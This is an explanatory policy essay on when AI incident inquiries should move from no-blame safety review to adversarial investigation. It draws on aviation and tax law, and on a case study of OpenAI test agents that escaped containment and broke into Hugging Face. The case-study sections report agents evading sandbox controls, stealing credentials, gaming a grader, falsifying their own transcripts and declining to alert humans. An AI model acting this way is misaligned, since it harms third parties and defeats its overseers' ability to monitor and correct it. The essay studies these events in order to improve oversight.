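# When an AI Incident Inquiry Should Turn from Safety Review to Adversarial Investigation: Triggers, Protected Statements and Firewalls

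## Safety investigation and adversarial investigation of AI incidents

An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system harms someone or something, or nearly does. There are two main ways to investigate a serious incident. A safety investigation, such as an air-accident inquiry, aims only to prevent a recurrence and assigns no blame or liability. An adversarial investigation treats some party as a possible wrongdoer and tests that party's account by compulsion, search or independent checking. A subpoena usually signals an adversarial investigation. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in August 2026. The subpoena concerned an intrusion in July, in which OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the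 AI-hosting company Hugging Face.

An inquiry can begin as a safety investigation and turn adversarial partway through. The hard questions are what should trigger the change, who decides, and what happens to statements people made while they still believed that nobody was looking for a culprit.

### What separates the two

The clearest legal model for a safety investigation is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010), which governs air-accident inquiries in the member states. Article 1 makes the prevention of future accidents their "sole objective", and under Article 5(6) they "shall in no case be concerned with apportioning blame or liability". Article 5(6) also keeps them separate from any judicial or administrative proceedings that do apportion blame, which courts and regulators remain free to pursue.

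| | Safety investigation | Adversarial investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Prevent the next accident | Establish whether a party broke a law or a duty |
| Powers | Access to the site, recordings and company records; power to examine witnesses | Subpoena, search and seizure; independent checks on what the party claims |
| Witnesses | Sources of information, with legal limits on the use of their statements | Possible suspects, or witnesses for a case against someone else |
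| Product | A public report with causes and recommendations | A charge, a penalty, a lawsuit or a decision to drop the matter |

No-blame and adversarial inquiries can both compel evidence, as the row on powers shows. Under Article 11, the investigator-in-charge of a no-blame inquiry can call witnesses, require them to produce evidence, and freely examine the relevant records of the operator and the manufacturer. The two kinds of inquiry differ mainly in what anyone may do with the results. Article 14 bars the use of witness statements for other purposes, unless a court or other competent authority decides that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the damage to the current investigation and later ones. Article 2 defines "causes" so that naming one implies no fault, and Article 17(3) stops a safety recommendation from creating a presumption of blame. The final report must also protect the anonymity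 of the people involved.

Article 4 requires the investigating body to be functionally independent of the authorities that certify aircraft and license crews, because those authorities' decisions may be among the causes of an accident.

### The case for starting without blame

People in safety work often take this argument for granted, so it is worth writing out. It has three premises:

1. Witnesses know things that are missing from the records.
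2. Fear of punishment keeps them from telling.
3. The lessons lost to silence cost more than the prosecutions that a no-blame inquiry gives up.

If all three hold, investigators should first ask what happened and leave the question of whom to punish for later, or for somebody else.

The first premise looks weaker for AI than for aviation. An AI agent can leave a log of its every action, and investigators can run the model again in similar conditions, which they cannot do with a crashed aircraft. But those logs do not show why a team chose a certain training environment, or who saw an alert and thought it unimportant. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) counts such organisational context (design decisions, oversight structures, escalation pathways) among the things an investigator needs. Some of it is documented, but some is known only to the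 people involved. The paper also cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure measures detection rather than testimony, so it supports the premise only indirectly, but it does show that even heavily instrumented systems depend a good deal on people noticing problems.

The evidence for the second premise is mostly an argument from incentives. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor wants to establish these same facts. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* likewise treats developers' reluctance to disclose anything that raises their legal exposure as an obstacle for lawmakers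 to remove. The argument is plausible, but neither work measures how much fear of legal exposure reduces disclosure.

Both individuals and firms may be afraid to talk to investigators. In aviation, the pilot or the mechanic comes to mind first. At an AI company, the firm may face far more exposure than any engineer, and its lawyers may have a large say in who talks to investigators. A promise that protects only the engineer may do little to reassure those lawyers, while the engineer can still worry about being fired if the promise protects only the firm.

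The third premise is a value judgement that depends on how likely the event is to happen again. For AI that likelihood looks high, because many copies of one model run at once and a fault can repeat wherever the model is in use. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, documented 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. When incidents recur like this, collecting them is useful. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites aviation and healthcare, where formal reporting systems gather enough accidents and near misses to support both single-case reviews and studies of patterns.

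The premise fails, though, when an employee has disabled a safeguard on purpose. The most useful preventive step may then be to remove the employee, and a prosecution would serve prevention as well as punishment. Investigators do not know at the start whether they have such a case.

### The case against

A wrongdoer who faces only friendly questions in the first weeks gains time. The usual worry is that records will disappear and witnesses will align their stories. AI evidence is especially easy to lose because logs expire and developers routinely replace model versions. Long delays can occur even when nobody is hiding anything. In July 2026, a model that the developer Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected this in late September and the police learned of it in early October. Nothing in this case suggests concealment, but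 a company with something to conceal could use two months to destroy records or coordinate its employees' stories.

A safety investigation may also protect the wrongdoer. If the law limits how statements to safety investigators can be used, a guilty party has a reason to tell them everything early, then argue that any later case against it derives from those protected statements.

The worry about time is fairly easy to address by preserving evidence early. The European Union's aviation regulation obliges everyone involved in an accident to preserve documents and recordings (Article 13), and the investigator-in-charge keeps custody of the physical evidence even when a judicial investigation is under way (Article 12). An AI equivalent would be a preservation order requiring that logs, model versions and documents be kept unchanged while an inquiry is open. Such an order can be issued on the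 first day because it involves no accusation.

Any protection strong enough to reassure an honest witness will also cover a dishonest one until someone can tell the two apart. An inquiry that begins without assigning blame therefore needs some way to become adversarial. Making every inquiry adversarial from the start would sacrifice the candour of all the honest witnesses to catch the dishonest ones.

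### What counts as an incident, and who must report it

Definitions of "AI incident" differ on whether to include events that harmed nobody. Sidhu and colleagues note that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the EU's AI Act count realised harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also covers near misses. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* also includes events that could have caused harm. The wider definition suits the candour argument better, because near misses have no victims and so usually no plaintiffs, which makes them the easiest incidents to be honest about.

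On paper, the EU has the most detailed reporting duties. Article 73 of the AI Act covers providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in employment, credit assessment or critical infrastructure. A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link to its system, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The European Commission's *Article 73* page says that reports go to national market surveillance authorities or to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

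Article 73's reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but it seems to cover almost nothing yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the rules Article 73 depends on, which determine which systems are high-risk. Under the amended *Article 113*, these rules apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027. They apply to AI embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reports. The recitals of the amending act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attribute the postponement to delays in technical standards and national authorities.

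A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that developers of the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, report under Article 55 instead. The EU did not postpone that duty. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists what appear to be the deadlines for these models. They resemble Article 73's deadlines but add a five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach. After the first report, the developer sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

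The AI Act's scheme for reporting serious incidents hardly amounts to a safety investigation in the aviation sense. Under Article 73, the provider investigates itself, and it may not alter the system in ways that could spoil a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*). The scheme's stated aims include accountability, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Aviation law also keeps the investigator apart from the regulator, whereas an AI incident report may go to the AI Office, which can fine the company that files it. The July amendments gave the Office a role in receiving incident reports and exclusive supervision of systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model,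 according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They also let the Office demand information, run evaluations and impose fines. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, puts the periodic penalties at up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a breach continues.

In the United States, the binding duties come from state law. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* counts three states that had enacted safety statutes for the most advanced models by August 2026. California's SB 53 normally gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and New York has adopted the same definition of the term.

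The federal process for AI incidents is new and mostly voluntary. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice form it was meant to fill in failed to load. According to Hoefer, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to work out how they should report. The next day the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation.

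Those practices centre on the "super intelligence control incident". An agent causes one when, without instructions, it does something significant that breaches its operator's limits or oversight, even if nobody outside the developer is affected. The definition excludes events in which an adversary directed the agent, for instance by planting instructions in a text that it reads. Developers should preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, look for root causes and write after-action reports. They can share what they learn, including from near misses, with the three agencies. This is close in spirit to a safety investigation, except that the developer conducts it.

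Congress has considered going further with the FRONTIER Act, which would add incident reporting, independent audits and an emergency authority, and would override state law on certain functions (*Congress moves at tech pace*, July 2026). Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* (2026) described what seems to be the same bill that month, from six House members of both parties, with auditors needing accreditation from the Commerce Department. The bill does not appear to have become law. In September, IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* said the chance of any AI safety legislation before the November election might be remote.

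### Proposals for independent investigation

None of these regimes sends in an outside investigator as a matter of course, and three proposals from 2026 try to change that.

The broadest proposal is *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which Zaheed Kara wrote in September for GovAI, an AI policy think tank. It starts from the Hugging Face intrusion, which California officials said fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the EU, but no EU rule required an independent inquiry. Kara makes seven recommendations. Reporting should extend to near misses, and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Sufficiently serious events should get an independent investigation. Governments should require more reliable attribution of agents, so that people can trace an agent's acts to a source. They should also specify which data developers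 must preserve, and pilot safe harbours to encourage candid early reports. Developers should have to plan their fixes, and somebody should check that they carry them out and that the rest of the industry hears the lessons.

METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. According to The Decoder, investigators would first establish the scope of the misbehaviour: which models took part, what safeguards were active, whether the agent tried to deceive people and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for root causes, such as a training run that rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned remedies would work. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training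 data. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early inquiries to get the basic facts out. Its plan combines elements of both kinds of inquiry, because the aim throughout is prevention but investigators take neither the model's account nor the developer's on trust.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air and rail accidents. Common Dreams' *Experts Call for New Federal Investigative Agency Amid Rogue AI Breakouts* quotes their complaint that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face case did so with OpenAI's consent. The new body could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, statute would protect some confidential information, investigations could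 be limited to a single agency, and they would open "only upon clear triggers".

That last phrase is the closest any of the three comes to addressing when an inquiry should turn from safety review to adversarial investigation, but it is about something else. Arnold and Llerena's triggers are for opening an inquiry, not for converting one already running. A single agency would make a rule for the change more pressing, since it is unclear who would take over if its investigators came across a crime. GovAI's seven recommendations include no such rule, and METR's questions, as reported, concern models, training and remedies. There appears to be no complete protocol for this change written for AI.

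Aviation has at least a partial trigger. Under Article 12(2) of the European Union's regulation, once it becomes known or suspected that "an act of unlawful interference" was involved in an accident, the investigator-in-charge must immediately inform the competent authorities. Relevant information also goes to them, within the limits on protected statements, and the safety investigation may continue. But the term takes its meaning from national law, where it brings to mind deliberate human acts such as hijacking and sabotage, so it does not easily cover an AI agent that breaks into another company's servers without being told to.

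## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and its several inquiries

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a routine test. The test, ExploitGym, gives a model a program with a known vulnerability and scores whether the model can turn that vulnerability into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full capabilities, so it switched off some of the usual safeguards and relied on a closed test environment to contain the models.

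The environment failed, and within about four months the intrusion had led to two published investigations, a letter from 15 states, two subpoenas and a lawsuit. The adversarial inquiries started separately rather than growing out of a safety investigation, and they began during the co-operative work or soon after it ended.

### What happened

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, an agent first left a message for others on 12 May, during a training run. The agent lacked a file it needed, so it left a request in an internal service that supplies software packages to the test machines. Other agents found the request and left their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around then.

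On 26 June agents gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Heavy agent activity continued until it took the service down late on 4 July, and only then did responders discover the administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and replaced it with a rebuilt version that fixed the known vulnerabilities. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents had a message board or why it mattered.

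By 8 July agents had regained internet access through a different flaw and set up a new board. Most of what outsiders know about the next five days comes from three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

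On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials left exposed online and posted them to the board. (OpenAI counts 14 credentials; Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones.) The next day agents exploited weaknesses in how Hugging Face handles uploaded data to run their own commands on its servers. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of its production workers, obtained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Around 700 agents took part. A large share stopped all at once early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

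Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attacker had accessed its data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about agents that had gone on to compromise more of OpenAI's infrastructure. Responders investigating the alert on 20 July found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials in its own response. The two companies had been investigating the same intrusion, Hugging Face from the victim's side and OpenAI from the agents' side. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

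### The inquiries side by side

| | OpenAI with CrowdStrike | METR and Redwood Research | Alabama attorney general | California attorney general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 19–20 July | 29 July | Announced 24 August | Announced in August |
| Powers | An employer's authority over its own staff and systems | None; the investigators worked by agreement | Subpoena | Subpoena, served 29 September |
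| Access | Its own systems, logs and staff | Data and people that OpenAI made available | Whatever OpenAI must hand over | Whatever OpenAI must hand over |
| Promises to witnesses | None described in its report | None described in their report | A subpoena carries none by itself | A subpoena carries none by itself |
| Product | Technical report, August | Public report, 26 August | No outcome known; the subpoena is the last known step | Lawsuit, filed 16 November |

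The table has no column for a criminal investigation. If a person had broken into Hugging Face's servers, one would expect the FBI to take an interest. How computer-crime law applies to an agent that nobody told to break in is a separate question. OpenAI lists Hugging Face and the maker of the package service among the outside parties it worked with, but doesn't mention notifying the FBI.

### OpenAI's own review

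OpenAI's review had the widest access and in many ways resembled a safety investigation. Its stated purpose was to reconstruct what the agents did, understand why the safeguards failed and prevent a recurrence. The published report names no employee. In it, OpenAI also acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response, an admission that a company intent on protecting itself might have left out.

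Lawyers were also involved in the review from early on. OpenAI describes CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm, as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel". In the United States, a company can often withhold the work that experts do for its lawyers from an opponent in litigation, and the company, not its employees, controls that protection. OpenAI was therefore collecting lessons and preparing for possible litigation at the same time, with some of the same people. This does not imply bad faith, since any large firm in its position would expect lawsuits, but OpenAI does not explain how it kept the two tasks apart, if it did.

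The report gives the least detail about human decisions. It covers the advice of 27 June in one sentence, without the reasons for it. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but OpenAI does not say whom the team told. Such facts cannot be recovered from logs of agents' actions, and they are the ones the people involved would have most reason to be guarded about. OpenAI says it is still separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents in training and testing, so a fuller account may already exist or may appear later.

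Containment also conflicted with preserving evidence. Responders wiped and reinstalled compromised machines, deleted accounts the agents had created and began rebuilding the affected cluster. These steps are sensible while an intruder is still active, but they can destroy traces. OpenAI mentions a controlled process for preserving the files that agents had left on an outside storage service, but does not say whether it copied its own machines before wiping them. A preservation order issued on the first day would have had to allow such emergency work, perhaps by requiring responders to make copies first.

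### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, because OpenAI invited them back to fill gaps they had pointed out in their drafts. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. OpenAI paid no fee but gave them free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000 by their estimate.

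Their main evidence was a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its written reasoning. For the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by searching for any agent that had used the main board. This was a large improvement because outsiders can check a mechanical rule, while a developer that picks out the relevant records can leave things out, even by accident. To check the set, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had pieces missing, they estimated that the transcripts covered a little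 over 90% of the activity itself.

That test is about as close as the investigators came to checking OpenAI's account. Elsewhere they had to rely on the company's word. OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the investigators read came from 7 July or later. They saw only one transcript from before the 6 July rebuild, which had cleared the earlier message board from the live service. For the days in between, they relied on OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing.

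The scope was also limited to seven questions, agreed between OpenAI and the investigators, about the models and the test: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they concealed it, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, although METR has argued elsewhere that such an investigation should cover this. The questions did not cover the decision of 27 June to let the run continue, which fell within the period under investigation.

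OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. In return, the investigators could describe the terms of the engagement and state at the top whether anything important was missing. They stated that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these in the public report, so many of the published extracts are paraphrases. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

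METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and a harsh report might discourage the next company from inviting anyone in. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that this consideration affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. An investigator who needs the company's permission has a reason to hold back, as does a witness who fears punishment.

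#### Falsified records and a compromised analyst

The agents had tampered with some of the evidence. Roughly 7% of the transcripts, at least 96 of them, contain faked records of what an agent did. The investigators found only small, obvious fakes, all of them experiments. They searched for subtler ones and found none, but cannot rule them out. Agents could also have edited the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, since they had gained enough access to do so a day earlier. The investigators think it unlikely that agents made any edits that matter.

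The investigators also had far too much to read, since most transcripts were very long and many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). They handed much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about one in twenty of the attacking agents. It missed a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and such mistakes went unnoticed for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy of the model review the episode, it suggested that the first copy might have overstated the problem, because other agents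 on the board had approved the change.

Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the model lied to them, and that they might not have noticed if it had. This weakness is tolerable in an inquiry into lessons, given that three people could not have read the material unaided in six days. It would be much harder to accept in an inquiry that treated the model as a suspect. Using a model from another developer would have removed this particular conflict, but OpenAI would have had to let it read confidential transcripts.

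No one could rerun the research model mainly responsible for the intrusion, either. The investigators had no access to it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers also had none, because the company had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. OpenAI had good safety reasons to rule out a rerun, at least for a time.

### The attorneys general

*AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records* (Knowles, 2026) reports that a group of state attorneys general had written to OpenAI by 4 August. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* lists the 15 states and their demands: that OpenAI preserve all potentially relevant documents, data and communications, protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct from retaliation, and stop the tests until it could show that it could run them safely.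 The attorneys general also asserted that OpenAI may have broken state and federal law, including consumer-protection and privacy statutes.

The demand to preserve records came about two weeks after OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion, and after much of the emergency clean-up was done. Although it was a letter rather than a court order, it shows that a prosecutor's office can ask for preservation before deciding whether to bring a case.

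Alabama went further on 24 August with a subpoena for all potentially relevant documents, data and information. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) says the state is investigating whether OpenAI violated Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer-protection laws. The announcement refers to the company's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" as if that were already settled. This does not fit very well with the monitoring alerts and July repairs that OpenAI describes, because those controls existed even though they failed.

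California's investigation has taken longer and gone further. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), an article in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks that repeats a Politico story, reports that Bonta had signed a binding agreement with OpenAI, including security commitments, when he cleared its restructuring in 2025.

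Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). He accuses the company of making agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026).

### Why the agents did it

An agent's "motive" here means the purpose that appears in the reasoning it writes as it works. That purpose may not be what drives its behaviour, but it is the evidence the investigators had.

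OpenAI classes the intrusion as reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in a way the test's designers did not intend. According to OpenAI, the agents went to Hugging Face to find solutions to their tasks. Some tasks appear to have been impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI also attributes the intrusion partly to the models being very persistent and to messages from other agents that drew them off course. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded similar shortcuts.

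Wijk and colleagues agree about the impossible tasks but give a different reason for the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, so they hardly needed to steal answers. They held back because they wrongly assumed, based on a paper about ExploitGym, that an automated grader would read their transcripts and disqualify flags obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and scored perfectly. Instead they broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it.

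The evidence about the agents' motives is tentative. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol tag the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 as showing interest in the grader and 89 as showing interest in solutions or other agents' records. When it had to choose one main motive, it picked the grader for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not inspect the tags closely, and say that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

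An adversarial investigator would want to know whether the agents were looking up the answers, which is cheating, or researching how to fake an honest-looking record, which is preparation for deceiving an examiner. OpenAI acknowledges the tampering and agrees with Wijk and colleagues that its target was overwhelmingly the automated grader rather than human reviewers. But it presents the whole episode as a common and long-standing problem in AI research, which is a more comfortable description for a company facing subpoenas. The transcripts also show that agents often recognised that the attack was out of bounds. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which an agent did so.

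Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion four days before OpenAI told it whose agents were responsible. It could see an attacker taking credentials and code, but it had little basis for judging the motive, because the evidence that the attacker was trying to pass an exam was mostly in OpenAI's transcripts. A victim in this position needs the developer's records even to learn what kind of event it has suffered.

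The attorneys general focus largely on OpenAI's decisions, which the METR and Redwood agreement left out, rather than on the agents' motives. Alabama's attorney general asks whether OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe broke the law, and California's complaint is also about missing safeguards.

### Where a change of mode could have come

When suspicion arose depends on who is under suspicion. OpenAI had grounds to suspect its agents by late May, better grounds on 27 June and something close to proof on 5 July, but it treated each discovery as a technical fault to repair. Suspicion of OpenAI rests largely on how its staff handled those warnings, and outsiders learned the details from the company's own disclosures in August. A rule requiring evidence against the developer before an adversarial investigation could begin would therefore have delayed the investigation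 until OpenAI published that evidence. The evidence is also ambiguous, since an on-call engineer who lets a test continue may simply have misjudged an unfamiliar alert.

Nobody had clear authority to turn the safety review into an adversarial investigation. OpenAI's leadership, or the board committee that oversees safety, could have opened a misconduct investigation into employees, but a company cannot credibly investigate itself as a suspect. Wijk and colleagues had no power to compel anything and had agreed not to assess the company's conduct. If they had found signs of a cover-up, they could have complained to OpenAI, left, or tried to publish, subject to OpenAI's redactions. The attorneys general could open their own cases, and did, but had no say over an inquiry run under a private agreement.

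OpenAI's planned reforms cover when to stop a model, but the company describes no point at which an incident would pass from its own responders to an independent investigator. It is writing severity-based triggers for misbehaving models, and staff who receive an alert must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It will also specify who may stop a test, isolate a system or approve a restart.

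OpenAI could have promised not to discipline the people who talked, but that would not have bound Alabama or California. The outside investigators could have promised to leave out names, but they had no statute to help them resist a subpoena. The legal situation also changed between their visits. A researcher who spoke to them on 30 July was helping with a scientific puzzle, but by the second visit, on 5 August, 15 attorneys general had said that the company might have broken the law.

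Wijk and colleagues found the researchers forthcoming and report no change in their willingness to talk. That is mildly encouraging, but the questions were about agents and datasets, and nobody had to explain why they had ignored an alert. Alabama's subpoena, read literally, would cover any notes OpenAI kept of those conversations and the private drafts the investigators gave the company.

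## What a trigger is and how strong the evidence must be

A trigger is a rule stating what finding, at what strength of evidence and in whose judgement, changes the way investigators run an inquiry. Nobody involved in the Hugging Face inquiries had one. OpenAI's new rule for monitoring alerts governs only its own test runs, but it shows what a trigger has to contain:

- a fact to find: the alert may be real;
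- a standard of evidence: staff have failed to show within 30 minutes that it is false;
- a decider: whoever received the alert;
- a consequence: the activity pauses;
- a way back: somebody with named authority approves a restart.

Three triggers already in use, two for air accidents and one for tax audits, fill in these five parts very differently.

### American air accidents

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) normally has priority over any other federal body that investigates the same air accident. Under the board's own rules, reproduced by FindLaw, priority means first access to the wreckage and witnesses, and the exclusive right to decide when and how to test evidence. Under section 1131(a)(2) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, suspicion of a crime can affect this arrangement in two ways.

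The lighter effect follows when a federal law enforcement agency tells the board it suspects that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident. The board must then work with the agency to preserve evidence of the crime, but it keeps its priority. The agency does not need approval or have to give its reasons.

The heavier trigger applies when the Attorney General, in consultation with the board's chairman, determines that circumstances "reasonably indicate" that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident. The board must then give up its priority to the FBI, but it may continue its own investigation.

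That standard is hedged twice, since the circumstances need only indicate that a crime may have occurred. On a plain reading, this is far less than a prosecutor needs at trial, and it could be met even when a crime is less likely than not. Congress balanced the low standard by giving the decision to a very senior official. It provided no procedure for returning priority to the board.

Congress added both provisions in 2000. A speaker in the 1999 House debate called the handover a "carefully negotiated procedure" (Congressional Record). The word "intentional" was one point of negotiation. The Office of Management and Budget's *H.R. 2910* (1999), a statement of the White House's position, asked Congress to delete the word because it would exclude many environmental and other offences, but Congress kept it.

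The word would matter a great deal for AI, because the attorneys general suspect OpenAI mainly of inadequate safeguards, which is not an accusation of intentional crime. A federal AI board under the same clause would probably have kept priority throughout the Hugging Face inquiry. The clause also ranks only federal bodies, so Alabama and California, which did most of the adversarial work in that case, could not have used the trigger, and the board's priority would not have restricted them.

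### European air accidents

Article 12(2) of the European Union's aviation regulation leaves the decision to the safety investigators, since it requires the investigator-in-charge to report suspected unlawful interference. A nearly identical rule in South Africa's Civil Aviation Regulations, *Acts of unlawful interference* (2017), sets a slightly higher standard by requiring that the investigator "reasonably" suspect interference. It also lists whom to tell, including the police.

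Such a low standard is tolerable because meeting it has mild consequences. The authorities may take control of the site, but the safety investigation can continue. If the authorities open a judicial investigation, the safety investigator needs their agreement before running any test that could alter or destroy physical evidence. Under Article 12(1), they cannot delay the test for more than two weeks.

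The regulation has no procedure for reversing a trigger, and it hardly needs one, since the safety investigation never stopped. But nobody can withdraw information from the police once they have it. Another problem is that an investigator who depends on the co-operation of an airline, or of an AI developer, has a reason to be slow to suspect it, and the European rule takes effect only when the investigator becomes suspicious.

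### Tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has the most elaborate of these triggers. Its civil examiners work out what a taxpayer owes, and its criminal investigators build cases for prosecution. The agency's manual sorts signs of fraud into two grades. A first indication suggests that the taxpayer may have meant to deceive. The IRS's *Field Collection Fraud Development* (2024) defines a firm indication as a deliberate act to deceive or hide, and the evidence must show exactly how the taxpayer deceived the government.

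The agency calls the stage between the two grades fraud development. In collection cases, the officer, the officer's manager and a specialist fraud adviser agree on a written plan to find out whether the first indications will become firm ones. The officer and the adviser discuss the plan at least every 60 days. They drop the criminal side of the case if they cannot establish a deliberate act.

If firm indications do emerge and the case meets the agency's criminal criteria, the examiner must suspend the audit without telling the taxpayer why, according to the IRS's *Criminal Referrals* (2023). The examiner's manager, the fraud adviser and the adviser's manager must all approve the referral. The criminal investigators then have 30 working days to accept or decline it, unless they obtain an extension. If they decline, the audit resumes, and the examiner can refer the case again if new firm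 indications emerge.

*Greve v. United States*, the Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief defending one of these audits, shows how much evidence can accumulate before anyone considers it firm. James Greve ran a snow-ploughing business. At his first interview he admitted leaving about $108,000 of income off his 1997 return, and the examiner soon suspected that some of his bank records might have been altered. The fraud adviser noted an undisclosed bank account, many large cash transactions, and a house Greve had put into a trust when he learned of the audit. In early 2001 the adviser still thought the evidence of intent was insufficient.

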